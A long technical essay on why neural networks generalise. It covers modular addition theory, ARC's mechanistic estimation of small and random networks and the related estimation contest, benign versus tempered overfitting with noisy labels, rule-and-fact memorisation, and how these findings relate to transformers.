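Tian's theorem does cover training sets with missing pairs. A random sample of about p log p pairs, times a constant, is enough to keep the single-frequency solutions as local maxima of the quantity that training increases for each unit. For p = 127, p log p is about 615, and there are 16,129 pairs in total. In an experiment with 3,225 of them, a network trained with Adam learned wave solutions at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorised the training pairs at 0.005. Tian's explanation is that memorising solutions can exist alongside the waves when data are limited, and large steps can carry the weights towards them. This accounts for the failure but doesn't predict the learning rate at which it begins.

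Kumar and Sankaranarayanan come closest to the original puzzle. They proved that, for every prime from 101 upwards, a wide enough ReLU network can classify all its training pairs correctly while its accuracy on the other pairs rises from zero to 100%. This theorem uses a structured training set of nearly half the pairs, and a second theorem covers random training sets for large primes. However, in both theorems training starts from specially constructed weights. The training steps also have a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving when the loss is flat.

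In 20 runs of the same kind of training from ordinary random weights, with p = 31 and 512 units, test accuracy always rose from zero to above 90% while the training loss varied by less than 8%. A fresh output layer fitted to the training pairs reached 90% test accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output layer did. The hidden units therefore had useful features well before the network made good use of them. But nobody has proved that training from random weights leads to the constructed weights from which the theorems begin.

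We can't fill the gap simply by combining these results. The proofs that training selects a frequency mostly rely on the network's outputs being small, but a network that groks has usually fitted its training pairs before the waves become dominant. For the ReLU, He and colleagues' p = 23 paper proves only what a single gradient step does to a unit that already has one frequency. The step strengthens that frequency without changing its phase, and adds a wave at each affected multiple of it, about 1/r² as strong at the r-th multiple.

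### Why addition is easier than most tasks

For modular addition, we know the full data distribution, a table of p² pairs with no noise in the labels, so we can write the average gradient as a finite sum. A small network can also represent an exact solution, which has a short formula that researchers can look for in the weights.

The biggest advantage is symmetry. Adding 1 to either number always moves the answer by 1, which is why waves are the natural building blocks and why their frequencies separate in the gradient. He and colleagues' random-start theorem extends to every finite group, meaning any finite set with an operation that obeys a few of the same rules as addition and has its own counterparts of waves. XOR is addition modulo 2, so the two tasks on which theorists have followed training furthest have the same kind of structure.

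Photographs have symmetries too, but these determine much less. A cat remains a cat if we move it sideways in the picture, but knowing this doesn't tell us which pictures show cats.

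## How small must a trained network be before we can explain its weights?

The modular addition networks have thousands of weights, but researchers could tell what to look for from the symmetry of the task. Without that help, they get stuck on much smaller networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, trained small networks on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list, and published them as *AlgZoo*, a set of test cases for explaining a network completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but despite substantial effort it has failed to fully understand one with 432.

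### Deducing the accuracy instead of measuring it

These verdicts depend on what counts as an explanation. For ARC, explaining why a network is accurate means calculating its accuracy deductively from its weights. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers.

A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. If a network has to choose between ten numbers, we might estimate its accuracy at 10% before looking at its weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how mechanistic estimation differs from sampling. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but we try 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and the output is 1 on each. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because we have no reason yet to think that the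 other inputs behave like those 100.

Sampling sets the standard for accuracy. If a network's output has variance V, averaging it over N random inputs gives an expected squared error of V/N. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that deduction can always do as well in the same time. Roughly, it states that every architecture has an estimation algorithm, and every setting of the weights has an explanation about as long as the list of weights, such that:

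- the algorithm, given the weights and the explanation, takes about as long as N runs of the network;
- its squared error is at most V/N, for any N;
- it is mechanistic.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so this isn't yet a precise mathematical statement. As written, it also has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes the loophole by requiring a single explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

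The argument for the conjecture is informal. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a rough estimate gives 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 inputs. If the difference has a structural cause, such as two parts of the circuit using the same input, the explanation can include that cause. If the 49% is an accident and only ten of the bits matter, the explanation can list those ten, and the algorithm can then check all 1,024 combinations of their values.

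ARC also has a stricter test, called surprise accounting, which measures coincidences in bits. A weight that happens to have the sign we need adds one bit, and two numbers that agree to one part in 2¹¹ add about 11. The total includes whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy after the explanation. Optimisation is also measured in bits, and selecting one network out of 2ᵏ takes k bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the optimisation used to select it.

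### Ten parameters

The second-largest-number networks are recurrent ReLU networks, not perceptrons. They read the numbers one at a time and use the same weights at every step. The hidden units start at zero, and each new input x updates them by

h ← ReLU(Wh + xu),

where h lists the units' values, W is a table of weights between units, and u lists the weights from the input. After the last input, a final table of weights turns h into one score for each position, and the highest score is the answer. With d hidden units and n inputs, there are d + d² + nd parameters.

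The smallest network that ARC analyses for this task has two units and two inputs, which makes ten parameters. The second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one. We can rescale the units so that their input weights are 1 and −1, without changing the network's answers. The trained weights between the units then have the form

W = (−p, q; r, −s), with p and s between 0 and 1, and q and r at least 1.

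Call the inputs x and y. After the first input, the units hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). If x is positive, the second step gives

unit 1 = ReLU(y − px) and unit 2 = ReLU(rx − y).

Let D be the score for "the second number is smaller" minus the score for "the first number is smaller". The signs of the output weights make D equal to β × unit 2 − α × unit 1, with α and β positive. There are three regions:

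- If y is below px, only unit 2 is on, so D is positive. This is right, because y is less than x.
- If y is above rx, only unit 1 is on, so D is negative. This is also right.
- In between, both units are on, and D = (βr + αp)x − (α + β)y.

In the middle region, the network's answer changes where y = cx, with c = (βr + αp)/(α + β). A perfect network would have c = 1. In the trained network, βr + αp and α + β agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. Negative values of x give three more regions of the same kind, with q and s in place of r and p.

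The network is therefore wrong only in two thin wedges between the line y = x and the lines where its answer changes. Changing a slope of 1 by 1/2,048 turns the line by about 1/4,096 radians, so the two wedges together cover about 1/2,048 radians. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, so every direction in the plane is equally likely, and the error rate is the wedges' share of the full circle, 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate, and estimating it this accurately by sampling would take tens of thousands of inputs.

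In its surprise accounting, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of the four weights in W, 4 for comparing the coefficients in the four outer regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities, which makes about 40 in total. In the derivation above, the outer comparisons follow from the sizes of p, q, r and s, so 36 might be enough. Training plausibly used about this much optimisation, since it had to make those coefficients almost equal, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The analysis also shows that the network could be improved by setting p, q, r and s to 1 and the output weights to ±1, which makes c exactly 1 and eliminates all mistakes.

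This calculation gives the error on new inputs directly from the weights, which the generalisation bounds for larger networks mostly do not do. It does not explain why training produced those weights.

### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking every region works for a network with ten parameters, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The surprise from checking them all would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights, which is an upper limit on the optimisation that training can have used. The calculation would also take longer than sampling.

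The next network has four units, three inputs and 32 parameters, and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. This gave two estimates of the network's accuracy, one needing less computation than the other, and each is about as precise as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network than it is about the ten-parameter one, but the analysis was good enough to construct a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

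The 432-parameter network has 16 units, ten inputs and an accuracy of 95.3%. Sixteen units over ten steps have 2¹⁶⁰ conceivable on/off patterns, and although many of these can't occur, checking every region is out of the question. ARC looked for meaningful units instead, and found that units 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. After rescaling, their updates are approximately

unit 2 ← ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4) and unit 4 ← ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4).

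With the inputs 3, 5 and 4, they behave like this:

| After input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The sum is always the maximum so far (or zero, if every input has been negative), and unit 2 is the maximum without the latest input. Three more units build on these two. Unit 6, for example, computes the maximum of all inputs except the second-latest, minus the latest input. Leave-one-out maximums are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden units that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time.

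The analysis describes five of the 16 units. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained units to units in the handmade network. The five descriptions are approximate, and their errors matter more for the more complicated units. So we can't use them to calculate that the network's accuracy is 95.3% rather than, say, 80%. Testing the network on 10,000 random inputs would typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

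ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major research breakthrough, and has posed it as an open challenge. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggests testing a method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights. ARC expects that a solution would have to combine the search for meaningful units with the region-by-region approach, and that an algorithm would have to do most of the analysis.

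### Following a distribution through a random network

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied ReLU perceptrons with random Gaussian weights and the same number of units in every layer. They estimated each network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running it on any input. Their method starts from the weights of one particular network, whereas infinite-width theory usually fixes the input and averages over random weights.

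The method, cumulant propagation, describes the values in each layer by a few summary statistics, called cumulants, and calculates how the next layer changes them. First-order cumulants are the units' means, and second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the values are from being Gaussian. An exact formula gives the effect of the weighted sums between layers on the cumulants. Wu and colleagues approximate the ReLU by the leading terms of a series of polynomials.

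A tiny network shows what each order adds. Take one Gaussian input x with mean 0 and variance 1, two units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a third unit that adds their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. Each of the first two units has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. We can estimate the third unit's average output by treating its input as Gaussian, and then correct for the third cumulant:

| Statistics used | Estimated average output |
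|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.238 |
| Also the covariance | 0.153 |
| Also the third cumulant | 0.165 |
| Exact answer | 0.167 |

The covariance matters because the first two units are never on together, so their sum, |x|, varies less than it would if they were independent. The third cumulant corrects for the skew of that sum.

In a wide random network, each weighted sum combines many small contributions, so it is close to Gaussian and its low-order cumulants describe most of its distribution. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks as 1/nᴷ. To reach a squared error of ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs only about n/ε² operations, a factor of n fewer. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs, and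 a target error ε² of order 1/n² or smaller.

They tested ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, counted in arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers the gain was roughly 10 to 100 times, and in some cases more. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. (The gains are in operations, not time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling.)

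The advantage is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output unit's value exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. For probabilities around 1 in 570,000, the typical error was below 30%, even though a random sample of that size would almost never contain such an event.

### Why training breaks the method

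Cumulant propagation can drop the high-order cumulants because random weights make them small. But trained weights aren't random, and as ARC explains, training can make particular high-order deviations from a Gaussian much more important. The algorithm doesn't track these deviations.

Tracking only means and covariances fails badly for parity. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, then x₁, x₂ and their product have the same means and covariances as three independent values. The dependence first appears in the third-order cumulant, and for a product of k inputs it first appears at order k + 1. A network that has learned a sparse parity contains this kind of dependence, and tracking every cumulant up to the required order would take far too much computation.

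ARC hopes to give the algorithm advice about which high-order cumulants to track, and to update the advice after every training step. It compares this plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and updating the advice is the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder. If the plan works, explaining a trained network will require a record of its training. ARC suggests this may be unavoidable, because a search through many random networks could pick one whose average output is unusual purely by chance. The record of the search would explain that average even though the weights have no structure that explains it.

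By its 2025 account, the furthest ARC had got with trained perceptrons was a two-layer network with a very wide hidden layer, in which SGD trains only the output weights. ARC planned to approximate the output, before its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. The advice would store the polynomial's coefficients, which ARC believed an algorithm could learn alongside SGD. The output's cumulants are then infinite sums of products of those coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the algorithm has time to approximate these sums by brute force. For layers that are merely large, ARC had made partial progress but lacked a complete algorithm.

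In this setting the hidden units keep their random starting weights, so the network learns no features. The setting is close to the lazy regime, where kernel theory can already predict the test error for many tasks. The three second-largest-number networks are harder in almost every way, since training changed all their weights, they have at most 16 units, and they are recurrent. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random perceptrons, because reusing the same weights at every step allows more structure to arise by chance.

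### A contest for better methods

In 2026, ARC and the contest company AIcrowd ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which anyone could try to beat ARC's algorithms on random ReLU perceptrons within a fixed budget of operations. Trained networks are the long-term goal, but the contest didn't include them. The rules allowed sampling, although the organisers expected the best possible algorithms to work without it.

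In the first phase, the networks had 256 units per layer and 32 layers, and sampling did better than expected. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), reports that four teams independently arrived at the same set of 66,048 carefully spaced inputs. One of these teams cut its squared error by about 18% by correcting its sample with a cumulant-style calculation at an intermediate layer. jamesrahenry also compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling at several sizes. The analytic method did better at every width with 12 layers, but the two performed about equally at the contest's size.

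For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower, with 1,024 units per layer and 16 layers, which made cumulant methods more competitive, as intended. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports beating sampling by a factor of about 200 with an estimator that ranked around tenth on the public leaderboard in September. Covariances alone gave a squared error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Adding third-order cumulants reduced this to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, and an approximation of the fourth order that takes little compute halved that. The approximation uses constants fitted to sample networks, and 504aldo doesn't know why it works so well, so the estimate is not deduced purely from the weights.

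Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. These are public scores, and the prizes depend on a re-run with unseen networks. The scores fit Wu and colleagues' finding that cumulant propagation improves relative to sampling as networks get wider and worsens as they get deeper. They don't support the broader conjecture that deduction can match sampling on any network, since the best entries at 32 layers still relied on running the network.

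### Is this too much to ask of an explanation?

By everyday standards, we already understand a fair amount about the 432-parameter network. Five of its units track maximums, and this insight was good enough to build a more accurate network. It seems harsh to say the explanation fails because it doesn't produce the figure of 95.3%, when most people would say they understand how a bicycle works even if they can't calculate how often a rider will fall off.

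One reply is that a plausible explanation can leave out what matters, and this is hard to detect without measuring how much it explains. The network is wrong on almost one input in 20, and we can't tell from the account of the five units which inputs those are or how much the other 11 units contribute.

ARC expects neural networks to contain structures too complex for anyone to understand in full, and it isn't aiming for human understanding. By "explanation" it means a formal object that an algorithm uses to calculate an estimate. This object could be as large as the network and "as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". ARC's standard is stricter than everyday understanding in requiring an accurate number, but it doesn't require anyone to be able to follow the reasoning.

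This is a good defence of the test as a way to estimate how often a network fails, particularly when failures are too rare for sampling to find, but it is less convincing as an account of what "explain" means. If an algorithm deduced the 95.3% from a file nobody could read, we would know that the accuracy follows from the weights, but might learn nothing that helps predict how a different network will behave. ARC partly concedes this when it describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

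All of these estimates also need a formula for the distribution of the inputs. We have one for the second-largest-number networks and the contest's networks, because their inputs are Gaussian. For data such as photographs and text, we have only a collection of examples, which Wu and colleagues list as an open problem.

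## What changes when the data are real or the labels are noisy?

Most proofs that SGD learns the right features need a formula for the distribution of the inputs, as do ARC's estimates, and nobody has such a formula for photographs. Theorists can't avoid this problem by leaving the data out of their explanations, because no learning method does well on every kind of data.

### No learner is good at everything

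Suppose a task has seven yes-or-no inputs, so a target function is a list of 128 answers. A learner gets 64 of them and has to predict the rest. If every list is equally likely, the known answers carry no information about the others. Any learner then gets half of the unseen answers right on average, so one that beats 50% on some targets must fall below it on others. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Similarly, the learnabilities in kernel regression can't add up to more than the number of training examples.

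An explanation of why networks generalise must therefore include a claim about the targets. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that real tasks share a lot of structure and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit it. The paper measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Fewer than one in 1,000 lists of labels have a program more than 10 bits shorter than the list, so a list drawn at random almost never has much structure to learn. Real labels usually have structure that a learner biased towards short programs can exploit.

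A task that a short program can solve can still be hard for a network to learn. One line of code computes the parity of all the inputs, but noisy gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights provably does no better than guessing. To predict what a network will learn, we need to know which kinds of structure gradient descent picks up.

### What photographs have in common

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, so most of the variation between images lies along a few principal components. The variance of the k-th largest component falls roughly as a power of k. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) traces this finding for natural images back to 1987, and *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) reports the same pattern in CIFAR-10.

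The effective dimension summarises how uneven the variances are. Karkada and colleagues define it as the square of the sum of the variances, divided by the sum of the squared variances. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image varied equally and independently, the effective dimension would be 3,072. If the k-th variance were proportional to 1/k, it would be about 45. This measure counts only straight directions, but images may also lie near a curved surface with few dimensions. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) cites evidence that they do.

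However, a low effective dimension can make theoretical analysis harder. In their predictions for kernel regression, Karkada and colleagues treat all inputs as having about the same length. But for Gaussian data with an effective dimension of 45, the squared length typically varies by about 21%. With the ReLU tangent kernel, their approximation became less accurate as the effective dimension fell.

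### Simple statistics first

Refinetti and colleagues studied which properties of the images a network uses at each stage of training. They began with a single unit that separates two classes. Early in training, its weights point along the difference between the class means. Later the weights also depend on the covariances, and later still on the higher-order statistics.

As an example of what the second stage adds, suppose two Gaussian classes are centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and within each class the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second has variance 9. The difference between the means gives both coordinates equal weight, and a classifier with these weights is right 74% of the time. Dividing each weight by its coordinate's variance gives the weights (1, 1/9), which raise the accuracy to 85%.

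To study larger networks, Refinetti and colleagues made imitations of CIFAR-10. The crudest replaced each class with a Gaussian distribution that had the same mean and covariance, so its "images" were coloured blurs. Two others used image generators of increasing quality. They trained ResNet18 on each imitation from the same starting weights and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on blurs was as accurate as one trained on real images. For the networks trained on the two better imitations, this lasted about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

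A fully connected two-layer network also learned in this order. In the long run, it did better on real images after training on the Gaussian blurs than on images from the cruder of the two generators. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that accurate means and covariances matter more for such a simple network than the finer detail the generator supplies.

These experiments show what information a network is using at a given step, but they don't let us predict when it will move on to finer statistics, because the figure of 50 steps comes from running the training.

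### Why uneven data can be easier

In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) try to calculate how long the later stages take. They write each image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). For images whose statistics are the same everywhere, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, while the phases carry edges and other higher-order structure. Combining the amplitudes of a snake photograph with the phases of a bird photograph produces an image that looks like a noisy bird.

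In one experiment, a two-layer network was trained to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases had been swapped between the classes. At first the network did about equally well on both, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches, because it had started to use the phases.

They then analysed a single unit that has to separate two artificial classes that differ only in their phases. If the inputs vary equally in all N directions, the information exponent is 4, and SGD needs slightly more than N³ examples. For patches of 16 by 16 pixels, N³ is about 17 million. If the variances follow a power law instead, the number can fall to roughly N times a logarithmic factor. This speed-up is surprising because the variances are the same in both classes, so they can't be used to tell the classes apart.

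Most proofs about parities and hidden directions assume that inputs vary equally in every direction, so they may overstate how hard it is to learn from photographs. Ricci and colleagues proved a speed-up only for one unit and one altered wave, but they found a similar speed-up in experiments with convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Why test error can peak and fall again

Real training sets also contain wrong labels, and a network that interpolates has to fit those too. In a linear model, an extra weight can reduce the damage this does. Suppose the right answer is always 0, but the only training example has x = 0.1 and the wrong label 1. The model wx fits it only with w = 10, so at x = 1 it predicts 10. If we add a second input, which equals 2 for this example, gradient descent from zero fits the label with weights of about 0.025 and 0.5, and the model predicts only about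 0.52 at (1, 1).

The error formula for kernel regression gives the general pattern. Noise in the labels adds the noise variance times n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) to the test error. With d independent inputs of equal variance, this factor is n/(n − d) if d is below n, and d/(d − n) if d is above n. For 1,000 training examples:

| Inputs | Noise factor |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.25 |
| 500 | 2 |
| 900 | 10 |
| 1,100 | 11 |
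| 2,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1.11 |

A factor of 1 is unavoidable because the test labels are noisy too. The factor grows without limit as the number of inputs approaches 1,000, the interpolation threshold. There, only one set of weights fits the data, and some of those weights are usually very large. Beyond the threshold, many sets of weights fit the data, and gradient descent can find the smallest. Test error that falls, rises to a peak at the threshold and then falls again is called double descent. If the labels have no noise and the true rule is linear in the inputs, this model's test error has no peak.

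The last row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because the noise has little effect only as a result of the labels having little effect on the model. With 10,000 equal inputs, each learnability is only 0.1, so the model recovers a tenth of the true rule.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Unequal input variances can solve this problem. Suppose ten inputs with variance 1 determine the right answer, and a million irrelevant inputs have a variance of one millionth each. With 1,000 examples, the same formula gives the ten strong inputs a learnability of 0.999, and the noise factor is only 1.01. The model fits every wrong label exactly, but mainly through the weak inputs, whose contributions nearly cancel on new examples. In 2020, Bartlett and colleagues worked out when this happens in linear regression and called it benign overfitting.

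It depends on having far more inputs than examples. With a million examples, this model would be close to its interpolation threshold, and the noise factor would be about 100,000.

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies overfitting by how the test error changes as the number of training examples grows and the task stays fixed. Overfitting is benign if the test error approaches the lowest possible value, and tempered if it levels off above that value. It is catastrophic if the error grows without limit or, in classification, if the model does no better than guessing.

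When kernel regression fits every label, the harm from overfitting depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the overfitting is tempered, and the test error approaches α times the noise variance. Overfitting is catastrophic if the eigenvalues fall faster than any power law, and benign only if they fall extremely slowly. The derivation relies on the approximate error formula, but experiments agree with it. For the tangent kernel of a ReLU network on d-dimensional data, α is about 1 + 1/d. On ten-dimensional data, fitting the noise therefore adds about 10% of the noise variance to the test error, however many examples we collect.

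Ordinary networks trained until they interpolate also appear to be tempered. Mallinar and colleagues flipped some of the training labels in two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured the error on correctly labelled test images. The error stayed above zero as the training sets grew, and it increased roughly one for one with the share of flipped labels, so flipping 10% of the labels added about ten percentage points. Copying the label of the nearest training image would give the same slope, since that label would be wrong 10% of the time. Nobody has derived the slope for neural networks.

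Stopping training early avoids most of the damage from noisy labels. On the same MNIST task, a perceptron trained for a single pass through the data approached zero test error despite the wrong labels, while the same architecture trained to interpolation did not. In another experiment, a ReLU perceptron learning a constant function from noisy values came close to the best possible test error early in training, but the error rose as the network fitted the noise.

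*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes the difference between benign and tempered models in terms of information. If each two-class label in a set of 50,000 examples has a 10% chance of being flipped, any model that fits all the examples has to store about 23,000 bits of noise. Both kinds of model store this amount, but they differ in how much of it affects their predictions on new inputs.

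### When two-layer networks overfit benignly

Benign overfitting is provable for some two-layer networks, but usually with far more input dimensions than real data have. In *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) drew examples from two clusters centred on μ and −μ and let an adversary corrupt a small constant share of the labels. They used a network of any width with smoothed leaky ReLU hidden units, and trained only the first layer, by gradient descent on the logistic loss.

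They proved that the network classifies every training example as labelled, including the wrong ones, and that its error on equally noisy test labels is at most

η + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)),

where η is the share of wrong labels, n the number of examples, p the number of inputs and C a constant. If the clusters are far enough apart, the second term is tiny and the network makes almost no mistakes of its own.

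In high dimensions, the random parts of any two examples are almost perpendicular. The network can therefore fit a wrong label using the random part of that example, with little effect on its outputs for other examples. Frei and colleagues also proved that the losses of all examples fall at similar rates, so the mislabelled ones never dominate the gradient.

The theorem requires p to be at least C·n²·log(n/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure, and also at least C·n‖μ‖². Even if C were 1, the first condition with δ = 0.01 would allow at most 20 training images with CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs and 10 with MNIST's 784. For 50,000 images, each would need almost 40 billion inputs. The task is also easy because a straight boundary separates the classes, except for the examples with wrong labels.

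Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved a similar result with ordinary ReLUs and randomly flipped labels. They found a sharp transition between harmless and harmful fitting of the noise, which depends on properties of the data distribution. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) again requires many more input dimensions than training examples, and its inputs are distributed uniformly on a sphere. It shows that overfitting is benign if training gets close enough to the maximum-margin network and the share of wrong labels is below a certain constant. A new input is almost perpendicular to every training input, so the network's answer depends mostly on the biases, which favour the more common label.

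Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow can fit all the noisy labels while its test error approaches the best possible value, without the growing input dimension that earlier proofs needed. But they had to design the starting weights. Some units are ordinary random ones, which learn the smooth part of the target. Others respond only to a tiny patch of the input space and produce narrow spikes that fit the noise, much like the spikes for corrupted labels in Madhow and Wang's proof. We would not expect an ordinary random start to contain units of this second kind, so the result is compatible with the tempered behaviour that Mallinar and colleagues measured.

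### Learning a rule and its exceptions

Sometimes a network should memorise labels that follow no rule. The past tense of "jump" follows a rule, for example, but "went" has to be memorised. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Physical Review X, 2026), Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová calculate when one model can both learn a rule and memorise labels that don't follow it.

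Each input is a list of d Gaussian numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a linear rule, and otherwise the label is a random "fact". The training data don't mark which labels are facts, so during training the facts are the same as label noise. Unlike with label noise, the test covers both the rule on new inputs and the facts in the training set.

A linear model can't do well on both. Farné and colleagues show that kernel regression can, and that with many inputs only two numbers matter about the kernel. We can take it to be

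K = Aρ + Bρ²,

where ρ measures the similarity of two inputs. It is 1 for an input compared with itself and about 1/√d for two unrelated inputs. The linear term carries what the model has learned over to new inputs. The squared term is close to zero except when an input meets itself, so it lets the model store individual labels.

With the squared loss and no penalty on the weights, the best balance is

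B/A = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

For ε = 0.1 this ratio is 0.94. With 2.2 examples per input, the model then recalls every fact and misapplies the rule on 20.8% of new inputs. No method could get that error below 20.1%, even without recalling the facts. If B/A is above 0.94, the model still recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. If it is lower, the model needs a weight penalty to learn the rule as well as possible, and can then no longer recall some facts. For a wide layer of random ReLU units, B/A is only 0.36, which is too low to recall every fact and learn the rule as well as possible, whatever the share of facts.

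Even with the best kernel, error on the rule falls only as one over the square root of the number of examples per input, whereas the best possible error falls as one over that number. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes 100 times as much data with the kernel, rather than ten times. Farné and colleagues don't know whether a network that learns its features could reach the faster rate and still recall the facts.

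Farné and colleagues tested whether learned features help a network learn a rule while memorising facts. In a training set of 6,144 CIFAR-10 images, the rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were 1,228 cars with random labels. They trained convolutional networks, froze the hidden layers and refitted the output layer with different weight penalties. With random hidden layers, the output layer that best told cats from dogs failed to reproduce the labels of many cars. With the hidden layers of a trained four-layer network, the output layer that best told cats from dogs also reproduced every car's label. Farné and colleagues point out that this doesn't show why training produces such features, or that the extra depth is the cause.

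### What we can predict for MNIST and CIFAR-10

For a perceptron in the lazy regime, we can predict the test error quite well without training it, though Karkada and colleagues' approximation is less accurate on MNIST than on images like those in CIFAR-10. If the perceptron learns features, we can predict roughly which polynomials of the input it will learn first, and that it will use means and covariances before finer detail. If we flip a tenth of the labels and train it until it fits every label, we can expect about ten percentage points of extra error, but only because others have measured this on similar tasks.

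We can't yet predict the accuracy of a perceptron that learns features. Zhang and colleagues' 512-unit network got 50.5% of CIFAR-10 test images right, and no theory lets us derive that number from the images, the starting weights and the learning rate. We also can't calculate at which step such a network will start to use higher-order statistics, or when to stop training on noisy labels.

Simon and colleagues write that data distributions "have defied simple characterization". The covariance of the pixels and a polynomial decomposition of the labels are enough to explain how kernel regression generalises, but nobody knows what we would have to measure in the data to explain networks that learn features.

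## Which findings about small networks hold for large transformers?

Most of the networks in the previous sections are perceptrons or small image networks. Large language models are transformers with billions of weights, and size is not the only difference. Transformers have attention layers, which compute from the text how much each token draws on each earlier one. They are usually trained with Adam or AdamW instead of plain SGD. Their inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so one can't move from one text to another in small steps, as one can between images. Pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token, goes through most of the text only once or a few times.

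Going through the text only once removes much of the original puzzle. If a batch is new to the model, its loss before the update is a test loss, so training and test loss are nearly the same. OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, or about 570 per parameter, so it could not interpolate them. Most proofs about feature learning assume that SGD never reuses an example, which is nearly true here, though false for CIFAR-10.

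We still need to explain why the loss falls as fast as it does and how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data, which a low test loss doesn't show. Huang, Wen and colleagues, in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, studied a one-layer transformer that follows a value through a chain of updates and writes down each intermediate result. They proved that gradient descent trains it to solve short chains. If the updates are rotations of a cycle, the trained model also solves much longer chains. If the updates are arbitrary permutations of several items, the guarantee extends only to chains a constant factor longer, and the model did poorly on long chains in experiments.

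Only one rotation moves a given position on the cycle to another, but 24 of the 120 permutations of five items move the first item to second place. A model can therefore look up the wrong permutation and still give the right answer. Both models do well on chains of the training length, so testing them at that length would not reveal the difference. Nobody has a comparable theorem for ordinary text.

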